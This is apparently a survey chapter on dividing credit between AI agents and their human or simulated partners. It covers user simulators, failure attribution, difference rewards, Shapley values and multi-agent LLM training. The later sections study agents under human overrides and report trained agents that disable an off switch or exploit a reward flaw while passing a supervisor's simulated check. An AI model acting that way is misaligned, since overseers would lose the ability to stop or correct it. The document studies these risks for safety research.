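A simulator that follows its instructions perfectly might still behave differently from a real customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with each person attempting four. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. The researchers also ran all 115 retail tasks with four simulators, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on the simulator.

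The 18 tasks were chosen to cover six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks it had never solved in simulation, but only 39.0% of those it had solved three times out of five. Simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, since an agent that fails a task five times by bad luck will tend to do better on a new attempt with any user. Regression to the mean can't explain the result for the moderate tasks, which moved further from the average.

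The agent's success rate also differed by dialect. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent also chose the right action but filled in the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. Understanding customers who speak differently is part of a support agent's job, so this gap should not be treated as the users' contribution to failure.

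*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

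Agents probably score higher with simulated users because those users are easier to deal with. When GPT-4o played the user, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. Simulators also tended to provide more details up front and were less likely to accuse the agent of anything. But agents scored lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users than they did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions, so a low score isn't evidence that a simulated user is realistic.

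The participants also judged whether the task had succeeded. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's database check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Customers can't see the database and may wrongly believe that a refund has gone through. The check also requires an exact match with one expected result, so it can reject a solution that would have satisfied a real customer. There is little point in assigning fault for a failure when the check's result and the customer's judgment differ on whether the task failed.

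In both studies, people acted out written instructions in English, so the results may not carry over to customers with real money at stake. The studies also covered only tasks in which the user has no tools, so they don't show whether the 99% scores on telecom would hold with human users who make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button.

Grading simulators and keeping the good ones can solve the problem only if the grading detects their faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested grading methods by planting ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring a particular agent. Of four existing sets of measures, two caught six kinds of fault, one caught five, and the set from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* caught none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. The researchers'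 own measures caught all ten, but they designed these after seeing where the others failed. The tests also used sessions in which people built things like web apps, so the existing measures had to work outside their original settings.

### Sorting failures by who caused them

Instead of removing the user from the test, an evaluator can read the failed conversations and decide who was responsible for each. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, did this for 483 conversations between people and GPT-5.2 from the study with 451 participants. The agent succeeded in 61% of them. Among the failures that received a label, they attributed 21% to the user. They also calculated an adjusted success rate that leaves out failures caused by the user or the test environment:

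$$\text{adjusted success} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures caused by the agent}}$$

This came to 75%. Working backwards, a typical 100 conversations contained roughly 61 successes, 20 failures by the agent, 8 by the user and 11 by the environment, such as running out of turns. (These are approximate because Kantharuban and Mueller averaged over the airline and retail tasks.)

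Seshadri and colleagues had reached a very different answer when they labelled 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users by hand.

| Who caused the failure | People, Seshadri and colleagues | Simulated users, Seshadri and colleagues | People, Kantharuban and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% | about 52% |
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% | 21% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% | not a category |
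| Other, including the environment | 2.2% | 8.9% | about 27% |

The share of failures attributed to real users is three times as high in the study of GPT-4o as in the study of GPT-5.2. The difference between the agents doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o is much weaker and we'd expect more of its failures to be caused by the agent. The studies also differed in their tasks, participants and labelling, and the labelling may well be the most important factor.

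Kantharuban and Mueller gave GPT-5.6 Terra each failed conversation along with the user's instructions and the criteria for success, and had it name one primary cause. A researcher reviewed three batches of 100 and refined the categories after each. In the last batch the researcher changed only one label, and the model then labelled the rest using the fixed categories. This sounds like 99% accuracy, but the researcher saw the model's answer before judging it, which makes agreement more likely. A better test would compare the model's labels with those of several people working independently. (Whether automatic labelling works for longer runs with many agents is a separate question.)

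Choosing a single cause is also hard. In one retail conversation, a customer gave a first name, a postcode and the user ID "noah_ito_3850", but wouldn't state a surname. The agent kept asking for it, and the conversation stalled. The failure is labeled as the agent's fault because the surname was visible in the ID. But the retail policy in τ²-Bench requires agents to verify customers by email or by name and postcode, even when the customer has already given a user ID. One could reasonably blame the customer for withholding the name, the agent for being pedantic, or whoever wrote the policy.

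Another problem with the adjusted success rate is that it removes the user's failures but keeps the user's successes. If a customer corrects the agent's mistake and the task succeeds, the conversation still counts in the agent's favour. Jain and Sandhu found user violations in 24.4% of successful runs across all their domains, mostly information given too early, so agents may often receive undeserved help. A fair adjustment would have to examine the successes as closely as the failures.

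We can also check the adjustment against results from Kantharuban and Mueller, who ran the same agent on the same tasks with a range of simulated users. The adjusted rate, which leaves out other parties' failures, ranged from 30% to 85%, and the lowest figures came from simulators that ran on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. If the adjustment isolated the agent's ability, the rate should have been about the same each time. A confused user can lead the agent into a mistake that the labeller then attributes to the agent. The 75% is therefore best read as how often the agent succeeded with these particular people, after some of the failures have been set aside.

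### Did the partners cooperate at all?

All of these methods start from whether the task succeeded. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the partners worked together at all. Its setting is *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. In some kitchens, a wall separates the cooks from what they need, so neither can make soup alone. In others, one cook can do everything while the other stands idle. A team in the second kind of kitchen may score well even if one partner is useless, particularly if a person is making up for the agent's failings.

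Their measure describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and its effects. Two actions are interdependent if something that one partner brings about is a precondition for what the other does later:

$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}), \qquad i \neq j$$

Here $a_j^t$ is partner $j$'s action at time $t$, $\text{add}$ is the set of facts it makes true, and $\text{pre}$ is the set of facts that must hold for partner $i$'s action $k$ steps later. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first cook's action makes "onion on counter" true, and the second cook's action depends on that fact.

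Some exchanges achieve nothing, so Biswas and colleagues count an interdependence as *constructive* only if it meets two further conditions. First, the object must end up as part of the goal, such as an onion in a finished soup. Second, the giver must not get the object back in the same state later, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. Two cooks who only pass an onion back and forth therefore have no constructive interdependence.

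Biswas and colleagues paired people, and models of people, with leading agents trained to work with unfamiliar partners. The teams consistently showed little constructive interdependence, and the agents often failed to respond when a partner tried to cooperate. Earlier researchers had described these agents as cooperative because their teams scored well, but teams with higher scores did not necessarily cooperate more. In preliminary experiments, adding the measure of constructive interdependence to the training reward increased cooperation without lowering the task score.

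The measure shows that one partner used what the other had done, but not that they needed it. A handover counts even if the second cook could have fetched the onion just as quickly. The measure also misses useful behaviour that doesn't involve an object, such as keeping out of a narrow corridor or making a second soup at the same time. More cooperation isn't always better, since a plan that depends on a handover fails if the partner doesn't take part.

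Conversation is even harder to describe in these terms. In the SIM card task, the agent contributed only advice, which the measure would count only if the analyst made "the agent has asked" a precondition for reseating the card. That precondition holds for a simulated user that follows its instructions, because it reseats the card only when asked. But a real customer can do so without being asked, so the analyst would have to know whether that customer would have thought of it on their own.

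## How is credit for a joint result divided during training?

A trainer needs an estimate of an agent's contribution for every update, often thousands of times, while an evaluator can make the estimate once, after the fact. The simplest approach to training is to skip the estimate and give every member the team's reward.

### Giving everyone the team's reward

Many training methods make an agent's actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If agent $i$ took action $a_i$ and the team earned $R$, the update is proportional to

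$$R\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what the agent has observed, $\pi_i$ is its policy, and $\theta_i$ is the policy's adjustable numbers. The gradient is the direction of change in $\theta_i$ that makes $a_i$ more likely. If the support agent does nothing and the customer fixes the phone alone, $R$ is 1 and training makes doing nothing more likely, which is known as free-riding.

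Over enough calls, such errors cancel out. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, note that shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but that every update also includes the effects of the other agents' luck. Suppose the user switches off airplane mode in half of all calls, whatever the agent does, and mobile data then works 60% of the time if the agent enables roaming and 30% of the time if it doesn't. If we compare one call of each kind, the probability that only the call with roaming enabled succeeds is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, and the probability that only the other call succeeds is $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$. If the user behaves the same way in both calls, these probabilities fall to 0.36 and 0.06. The average benefit of enabling roaming is 0.3 either way, but keeping the user's behaviour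 the same halves the number of comparisons that wrongly favour doing nothing.

The noise gets worse as teams grow. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 1999 paper, simulated agents chose which night of the week to go out, and the total reward depended on attendance. When all seven nights counted, agents that received the total reward took 6,500 weeks to learn a good arrangement, more than 30 times as long as agents whose reward subtracted what the total would have been without them. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a version with 168 agents, where a single agent's choice barely affects the total.

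Rewarding only the member whose work was used is one way to address free-riding, but it can misjudge each member's effect on the result. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, several agents answer a question and a router, a program that picks one answer to deliver, picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time. If both agents 1 and 2 are correct, agent 1 receives an average reward of 0.8, although the team would have done just as well without it. If only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 receives no reward but also no penalty, even though its presence cuts the team's success rate from 100% to 20%. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains each agent to maximise its own reward from being picked, and that the resulting error equals the reward it takes from its competitors.

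### Difference rewards and the Shapley value

The agents that learned quickly in the 1999 experiment used an early form of the difference reward:

$$D_i = R(\mathbf{a}) - R(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)$$

Actor $i$'s difference reward is the team's reward minus what it would have been if $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$ and everyone else had acted as they did. In the phone repair, the natural default is to do nothing. When both parties act, the agent's difference reward is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and the user's is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. These add up to 1.0, although the pair raised the chance of success by only 0.8. The joint gain of 0.2 disappears if *either* party does nothing, so both difference rewards include it.

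The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging what each actor adds over every order in which the actors could join one at a time.

| | Agent | User | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining first | $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ | $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ | 0.6 |
| Joining second (the difference reward) | $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ | $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ | 1.0 |
| Average of both orders (the Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

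The Shapley value splits the joint gain equally, so the shares add up to what the pair achieved. This makes it suitable for dividing a fixed sum, such as a bonus. But the agent's 0.3 is an average of two different effects, so it doesn't predict the result of any single experiment. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that once actors interact, no set of fixed numbers, one per actor, can add up to the correct value for every possible group.

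Double counting does no harm in training, where each agent's reward only has to indicate which of that agent's actions help. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) explains that the term subtracted from the team's reward to get an agent's difference reward doesn't depend on that agent's action, so any action that improves the difference reward also improves the team's reward.

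The Shapley value lacks this guarantee if we calculate it by removing actors. Suppose that resetting the customer's line raises the chance of success by 0.6 when the user does nothing, but lowers it by 0.2 when the user has just fixed the phone. The agent's Shapley value is the average over both orders of adding the actors, which is $+0.2$. If this user always fixes the phone, training on that value would reinforce a harmful action, whereas the difference reward would correctly be $-0.2$. Ben-Gal and Tong instead replace missing actors with their average behaviour. A user who always fixes the phone would then fix it in every comparison, so the agent's credit would be $-0.2$ in both orders.

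Difference rewards also require much less computation. For ten actors, they require 11 evaluations, the real result and one alternative per actor, while an exact Shapley calculation requires the value of all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible groups. For twenty actors, the numbers are 21 and over a million. Sampling some of the orders reduces the computation needed for the Shapley value but makes it less precise.

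*Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the difference reward with the shared reward in teams of two and four drones. Teams trained on the difference reward learned faster and performed better at the end of training. The advantage was larger with four drones, as we'd expect if the benefit comes from removing the noise that teammates' actions add to the reward.

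### Learning the comparison from experience

Difference rewards have two practical drawbacks. They usually need a simulator that can replay each situation with one action replaced by a default, and someone has to choose that default. Doing nothing is a sensible default for a support agent, but a car whose controller does nothing may drive off the road.

Foerster and colleagues designed counterfactual multi-agent (COMA) policy gradients to avoid both. During training, a neural network called a critic sees all the actors' actions and learns to estimate $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, the total reward to expect after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. In place of a default action, COMA uses the average over everything the actor might have done:

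$$A_i = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\,Q(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i'))$$

Suppose the user switches off airplane mode, and the agent enables roaming half the time. The average is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Enabling roaming therefore earns a credit of $+0.2$, and doing nothing earns $-0.2$ even though the user often fixes the phone without the agent's help.

But these numbers are poor measures of contribution. Once the agent enables roaming 95% of the time, the average rises to 0.88 and the credit for enabling it falls to 0.02. Enabling roaming still raises the chance of success by 0.4, but the agent has almost nothing left to learn about it. An auditor who treated the training signal as a measure of contribution would wrongly conclude that a well-trained agent contributes little.

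In tests on small battles from the video game StarCraft, where each unit was a separate agent with a limited view, COMA did significantly better on average than other methods that used a critic. Amato calls it very influential but notes that newer methods tend to outperform it, so few people use it today. The critic is hard to apply to a real support call because it needs the user's actions as input. A simulator records these actions, but a phone company can't see what the customer pressed.

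### Teams of language models

Training a critic for a language model takes a lot of compute because the model's actions are long texts. A popular alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. For a team, the simplest version gives every member the same score.

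*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents CCPO, a method that tries to give each member of a team its own score. The team has a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning about a maths problem, and a Solver, which reads that reasoning and gives the answer.

1. The pair attempts each problem four times, and a program marks the answers.
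2. The Solver attempts the problem another four times without the Thinker's text.
3. For each pair of attempts, CCPO subtracts the Solver's solo mark from the team's mark. The Thinker gets $+1$ if only the team was right, $-1$ if only the Solver alone was right, and 0 if the results match.
4. CCPO rescales these differences using running averages, limits extreme values, and compares each with the others for the same problem.
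5. The Solver can't be removed, since there would be no answer. Its reward mixes the team's mark and the solo mark, with more weight on the team's mark if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

Li and colleagues trained pairs on the MATH dataset and compared CCPO with GRPO using shared rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of their tests.

| Base model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
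|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

Across all five tests, CCPO did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. But each result comes from a single training run, and AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a 10-point change means a difference of four problems. CCPO also used more computation. With a different training algorithm, GSPO, and pairs built from a single base model, CCPO did better in four comparisons, worse in three and equally well in three.

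The Thinker's credit may also not work as intended. Suppose that the team gets the first two of its four attempts right, and the Solver alone gets all four right. Subtracting the solo results from the team's gives 0, 0, −1 and −1. After the comparison within the group, these have the same effect on the Thinker as shared rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the Solver's solo attempts instead go right, wrong, right, wrong, the differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0. The Thinker then gets the same credit for its first text, which led to a correct answer, as for its fourth, which led to a wrong one. Comparing attempts at the same problem already removes the Solver's average solo performance, so subtracting a separate solo attempt mostly adds noise.

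Some of the gain may come from the Solver's mixed reward. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after CCPO training, the Qwen2.5 7B Solver scored 76.0% on MATH500, slightly more than the 75.4% of the full pair trained with shared reward. The Llama Solver scored 52.0%, against 51.8% for the pair. The smallest model's Solver, however, fell to 56.4% without the Thinker.

Ben-Gal and Tong's theory helps explain the mixed results. They prove that a valid contribution signal has the same average effect as shared reward, so it can help only by reducing noise. Any noise in estimating the contribution reduces that benefit, and with only one teammate there is relatively little noise to remove. In their experiments, several copies of a small Llama model answered school maths problems and a router picked one answer. With nine agents, a contribution signal led to faster learning than shared reward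 and still worked at twice the learning rate. With three agents, there was no clear difference between the signals in training.

Credit can also be too coarse within one member's output. In *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), several agents propose solutions, and a central agent explains which is best and picks it. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding the whole text can reinforce wordiness, because the explanation also gets credit for a good choice. They trained the choice on whether the answer was correct, and the explanation on how it ranked against the alternatives. This raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark to 62.9%, from 61.3% with ordinary GRPO.

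### Which level gets the credit?

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) distinguishes eight levels at which training can assign credit, from the whole team down to a single token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. The survey covers 84 works up to May 2026, of which 48 assign credit or a reward signal at one of the five levels below. The examples use an imaginary phone company with a team of agents.

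| Level | Example | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | the decision to bring in a billing agent | 8 |
| Role | everything done by whichever agent is diagnosing the fault | 10 |
| Agent | everything one particular agent did | 23 |
| Turn | one agent's whole contribution at one point in the call | 5 |
| Message | the sentence asking the customer to check airplane mode | 2 |

The remaining level, between message and token, is the individual tool call. Of the two methods that work at the message level, only C3 estimates what would have happened with a different message. This gap is a problem for shared control because an agent that can't touch the customer's phone can affect it only through messages. Zhang also points out that a single objection from a critic can turn a 1,500-step run from failure to success, while uniform credit gives that objection the same weight as a routine remark.

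There is generally little research on dividing credit between several agents. Zhang's other survey, on credit assignment for language models, lists 56 core methods up to July 2026, and only four of them deal with multiple agents.

### When the other actor is a user

A support agent works with a user, whom the company can't train. Setting aside half the credit for the user serves no purpose, because that share will never be used to update them. The trainer can instead treat the user as part of the environment.

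*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with simulated users. Its state has separate parts for the tools and the user. Tool calls have predictable effects, while the user's replies are partly random. The agent's reward therefore depends on the quality of the simulation, and the agent can get credit for the simulator's mistakes. For example, if the simulated user answers a vague greeting by listing everything that's wrong, a successful repair reinforces the greeting.

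Training can also penalise an agent for doing the right thing. Cai and colleagues mention that this happens when tools fail silently or checking programs reject correct solutions. They argue that finer credit assignment can't repair an interaction that was faulty to begin with.

EAU uses a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, to supervise training. The coding agent reads the conversations and training statistics, diagnoses problems, and changes the simulated user or the rewards while training continues. In some randomly chosen conversations, fixed rules replace the language model that plays the user. The rules can release a piece of information only when the agent being trained has asked for it, so that agent gets credit for asking. The language model plays the user in the remaining conversations, which keeps the agent from learning to talk only to a rule-based user.

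On two small Qwen models, EAU's overall scores across its benchmarks were about 15% higher than those of the best earlier training method. But the supervising agent could also change reward terms and training settings and restart failed runs, so the headline result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better users. (A person who can override the agent creates a further problem, since the action that earns the reward may not be the agent's.)

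### Do credit signals find the steps that mattered?

More detailed credit helps only if it goes to the right steps. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Heady Zhang (2026) tested this for a single agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each step in 50 runs, Zhang restored the situation and replayed the agent's original action and four others it might have taken, at least three times each, letting every attempt run to the end. A step's contribution was the success rate after the original action minus the success rate after the alternatives. The test took more than 20,000 replays.

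The audit compared these contributions with several common credit signals, including a larger language model's judgment of each step and a hindsight score, which is based on the probability the agent's own model gives an action when the prompt includes the outcome. The first version of the paper reported that none of the signals identified the important steps better than chance. The hindsight scores mostly reflected the probability the model gave the action before the outcome was included, with a rank correlation of 0.75, so training on them would tend to reinforce whatever the agent already does.

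The first version also detected an effect at only 30.5% of steps, though many of the other steps may still have mattered. At 1,184 steps, every replay failed whichever action the agent took, but three failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%.

A later revision is more cautious about the main result because the replays proved to be an unreliable standard. Across two independent sets of replays, the estimated contributions had an ordinary correlation of 0.74, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.33. A few steps with large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation even if most of the other steps are in nearly random order. In the revision, the judge's scores have a weak positive relationship with the measured contributions, and it remains unclear whether the hindsight scores are useful.

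The revision also tested whether credit scores could show where to try a different action. Trying one at the steps the scores selected raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action there. But the success rate was only 3.3 points higher than when a different action was tried at random steps, a difference too uncertain to show that the scores had helped. Without the random comparison, the gain would have been attributed to the scores, although it came largely from trying a different action at any step.

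This setting made replay easy because it had one agent and a simulator that could return to any earlier point. Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves that replay measures a causal effect if both branches start from the same restored state and follow the same rules afterwards. Feeding the earlier text back into a model doesn't restore a database and may not restore the model's internal state. With a simulated user, the trainer must also restore the user and average over the user's possible replies. A real customer can't be restored, because someone who has already switched off airplane mode will remember the idea.

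## What does an agent learn when a person can override it?

Suppose a hospital is training a delivery robot, and a supervisor with a remote control can replace any of its moves. The robot chooses to drive fast through the lobby, the supervisor makes it wait instead, and the delivery arrives late. The low reward could count against the move the robot chose or the move it carried out. That decision affects whether the robot learns to avoid overrides or to ignore them. (With blended commands the problem is milder, because the robot's own command still has some effect.)

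### The chosen action and the executed action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the ordinary Markov decision process to cover this case. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds one function:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that the robot carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Langlois and Everitt call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. In an ordinary decision process the two are identical. If the supervisor replaces nine in ten fast moves with waiting, a virtual policy of always driving fast produces an empirical policy of waiting 90% of the time.

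The function takes the whole policy as its input, so it can also represent a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation and blocks the robot if it misbehaves there. It can also represent accidental changes, such as a damaged motor or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit cheap hardware.

### Why the training objective matters

Reinforcement learning algorithms solve for different objectives. In an ordinary decision process, the standard objectives all have the same solutions, so the difference doesn't affect the final policy. This holds only because the action the agent chooses is the one that happens.

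Suppose a delivery robot can reach the ward through the lobby or along a back corridor. A delivery is worth 10 if the robot drives fast through the lobby, 8 if it drives slowly, 2 if it waits there, and 6 if it takes the corridor. When the robot tries to drive fast through the lobby, a supervisor makes it wait nine times in ten, but never overrides its other choices. Trying to drive fast through the lobby is therefore worth $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.8$ on average.

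Reward maximization searches for the policy with the highest average reward, regardless of why that reward is high. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and favouring those that score well. Here the robot learns to drive slowly through the lobby, as the supervisor wants, and earns 8. But the same objective would favour a policy that defeated the supervisor if that policy earned more.

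Q-learning pursues a different objective, Bellman optimality:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. $P_A$ doesn't appear in this equation. Q-learning credits each reward to the action the robot carried out, so it credits the 2 to waiting and the 10 to the occasional fast run. The robot therefore rates driving fast as the best action and keeps trying to do it, although trying earns only 2.8. Langlois and Everitt prove that, in general, the equation's solutions are exactly the best policies for the same environment with no overrides.

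A third family of algorithms, which includes one called Sarsa, replaces the *best* next action with the next action under the current policy:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

With overrides, $a'$ could mean either the action the robot would choose or the action it actually carries out. The first reading gives the virtual policy value, and the robot again ignores overrides. The second gives the empirical policy value, and the robot takes account of future overrides but not the one about to happen. Entering the lobby is then worth only 2.8, so the robot takes the back corridor. Yet if it ended up in the lobby anyway, it would still try to drive fast, because it compares the actions there as though it could carry them out.

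| Objective | Route | Choice in the lobby | Average reward | Reason to avoid overrides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | lobby | slow | 8 | yes |
| Bellman optimality | lobby | fast | 2.8 | no |
| Virtual policy value | lobby | fast | 2.8 | no |
| Empirical policy value | corridor | fast | 6 | yes, but only future ones |

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) defined a safely interruptible agent as one that doesn't learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that a small change gives it to Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the Q-learning result to overrides that depend on the policy in arbitrary ways. They also reject an earlier suggestion that an algorithm's response to overrides depends on whether it learns about the policy it is currently following, because both versions of Sarsa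 do so and only one ignores overrides.

Q-learning converges to the override-free solution only if the robot carries out every action in every state again and again. If the supervisor blocked *every* fast move in the lobby, the robot would never learn the value of one. The empirical version of Sarsa may have nothing to converge to, because its equations sometimes have no solution.

The result for Q-learning also depends on which action the training log contains. If an engineer records the action the robot chose instead of the one it carried out, the same algorithm treats the override as part of the environment, gives "fast" a value of 2.8, and learns to drive slowly. A decision about logging can determine whether an agent has a reason to avoid overrides.

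Methods such as GRPO, which score whole attempts and credit the text the model itself wrote, are closer to reward maximization than to Q-learning. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a language-model agent trained this way to ignore overrides.

### What the trained agents did

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1 in either place. If the agent is about to act in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

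Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The payoffs imply the following averages, compared with 1.8 for an agent that chooses reality and always completes the task properly.

| Algorithm | Usually works in | What happens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | the supervisor aborts the task | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | the supervisor aborts the task | −2.6 |
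| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | the agent exploits the flaw there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | the agent passes the check and exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

Langlois and Everitt say the two lowest-scoring agents are arguably the best to have, because their repeated failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The highest-scoring agent gives the supervisor no such warning.

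Two further environments show a drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent passes a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa mostly left the off switch alone, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the reverse. The algorithms don't distinguish a supervisor's override from a random action caused by the whisky, because in both cases the executed action differs from the chosen one. An agent that ignores overrides therefore ignores the whisky's effects too. A designer can get the right behaviour in both environments only by deciding in advance which changes to log as overrides and which to treat as part of the world.

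### Three ways to learn from a takeover

Ignoring overrides makes sense if the supervisor is there only to prevent damage. But people who train robots often want the robot to learn from corrections. They let a person watch the robot, take over when it gets into trouble, and hand control back a few seconds later. They can turn such a takeover into training data in several ways.

| Method | Effect of a takeover on training | What it requires |
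|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | the robot imitates the person's corrections | good corrections |
| RLIF | the robot's last action before the takeover gets a penalty | well-timed takeovers |
| Q-OIL | the person's corrective actions get a bonus | roughly helpful corrections, and a separate reward for success |

Imitation is the oldest of these approaches. It teaches the robot how the person gets out of trouble, but not how to avoid it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of slowing down earlier. Imitation also gives the robot no way to become better than the person.

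RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) uses only the timing of takeovers. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then passes part of the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount of 0.9, the step before the penalised one loses up to 0.9, the one before that up to 0.81, and so on. This suits the braking example, where the mistake came well before the driver reacted.

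In simulation, Luo and colleagues paired the robot with experts of varying skill. The table shows the least skilled expert for each task, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | about 10 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walking | about 20 | 11.9 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
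| Hopping | about 15 | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

The experts performed the tasks badly, but a separate value function decided when they stepped in, which made them good at noticing mistakes. That is a generous assumption, though many people can tell that a robot is about to drop a cup even if they can't steer it well themselves. The random takeovers are a useful control because their timing carried no information. With them, most of RLIF's advantage disappeared in the first two tasks. In hopping, however, the robot still scored 75.1 on average, with large variation between runs, so part of that gain must have come from something other than well-timed takeovers.

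Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF on a real robot arm with a human supervisor. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate after seven rounds.

### When people actually step in

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) checked these assumptions against data from people. Eight participants with experience of remote-controlling robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. This gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, of which people controlled about 40,000. The researchers also trained a near-optimal policy for each task to estimate how good any action was.

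People tended to step in when the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had begun to fall. The researchers used the change in this value over the last few steps to measure recent progress. The robot's actions just before a takeover were almost as good as its other actions, which suggests that people were reacting to a lack of progress rather than to bad actions.

A model that predicted takeovers from stalled progress caught 60.6% of them in data it had not been fitted to, compared with 44.9% for a model that predicted them from bad actions. Only 17.5% of the takeovers predicted by the stalled-progress model happened. Stalled progress is therefore the better explanation, but it leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. The study describes participants as stepping in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their briefing used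 similar words, it may have helped to produce this pattern.

This finding raises a problem for RLIF. When a robot has made no progress for several seconds, its last action before the takeover may be no worse than the others, yet RLIF gives that action the full penalty.

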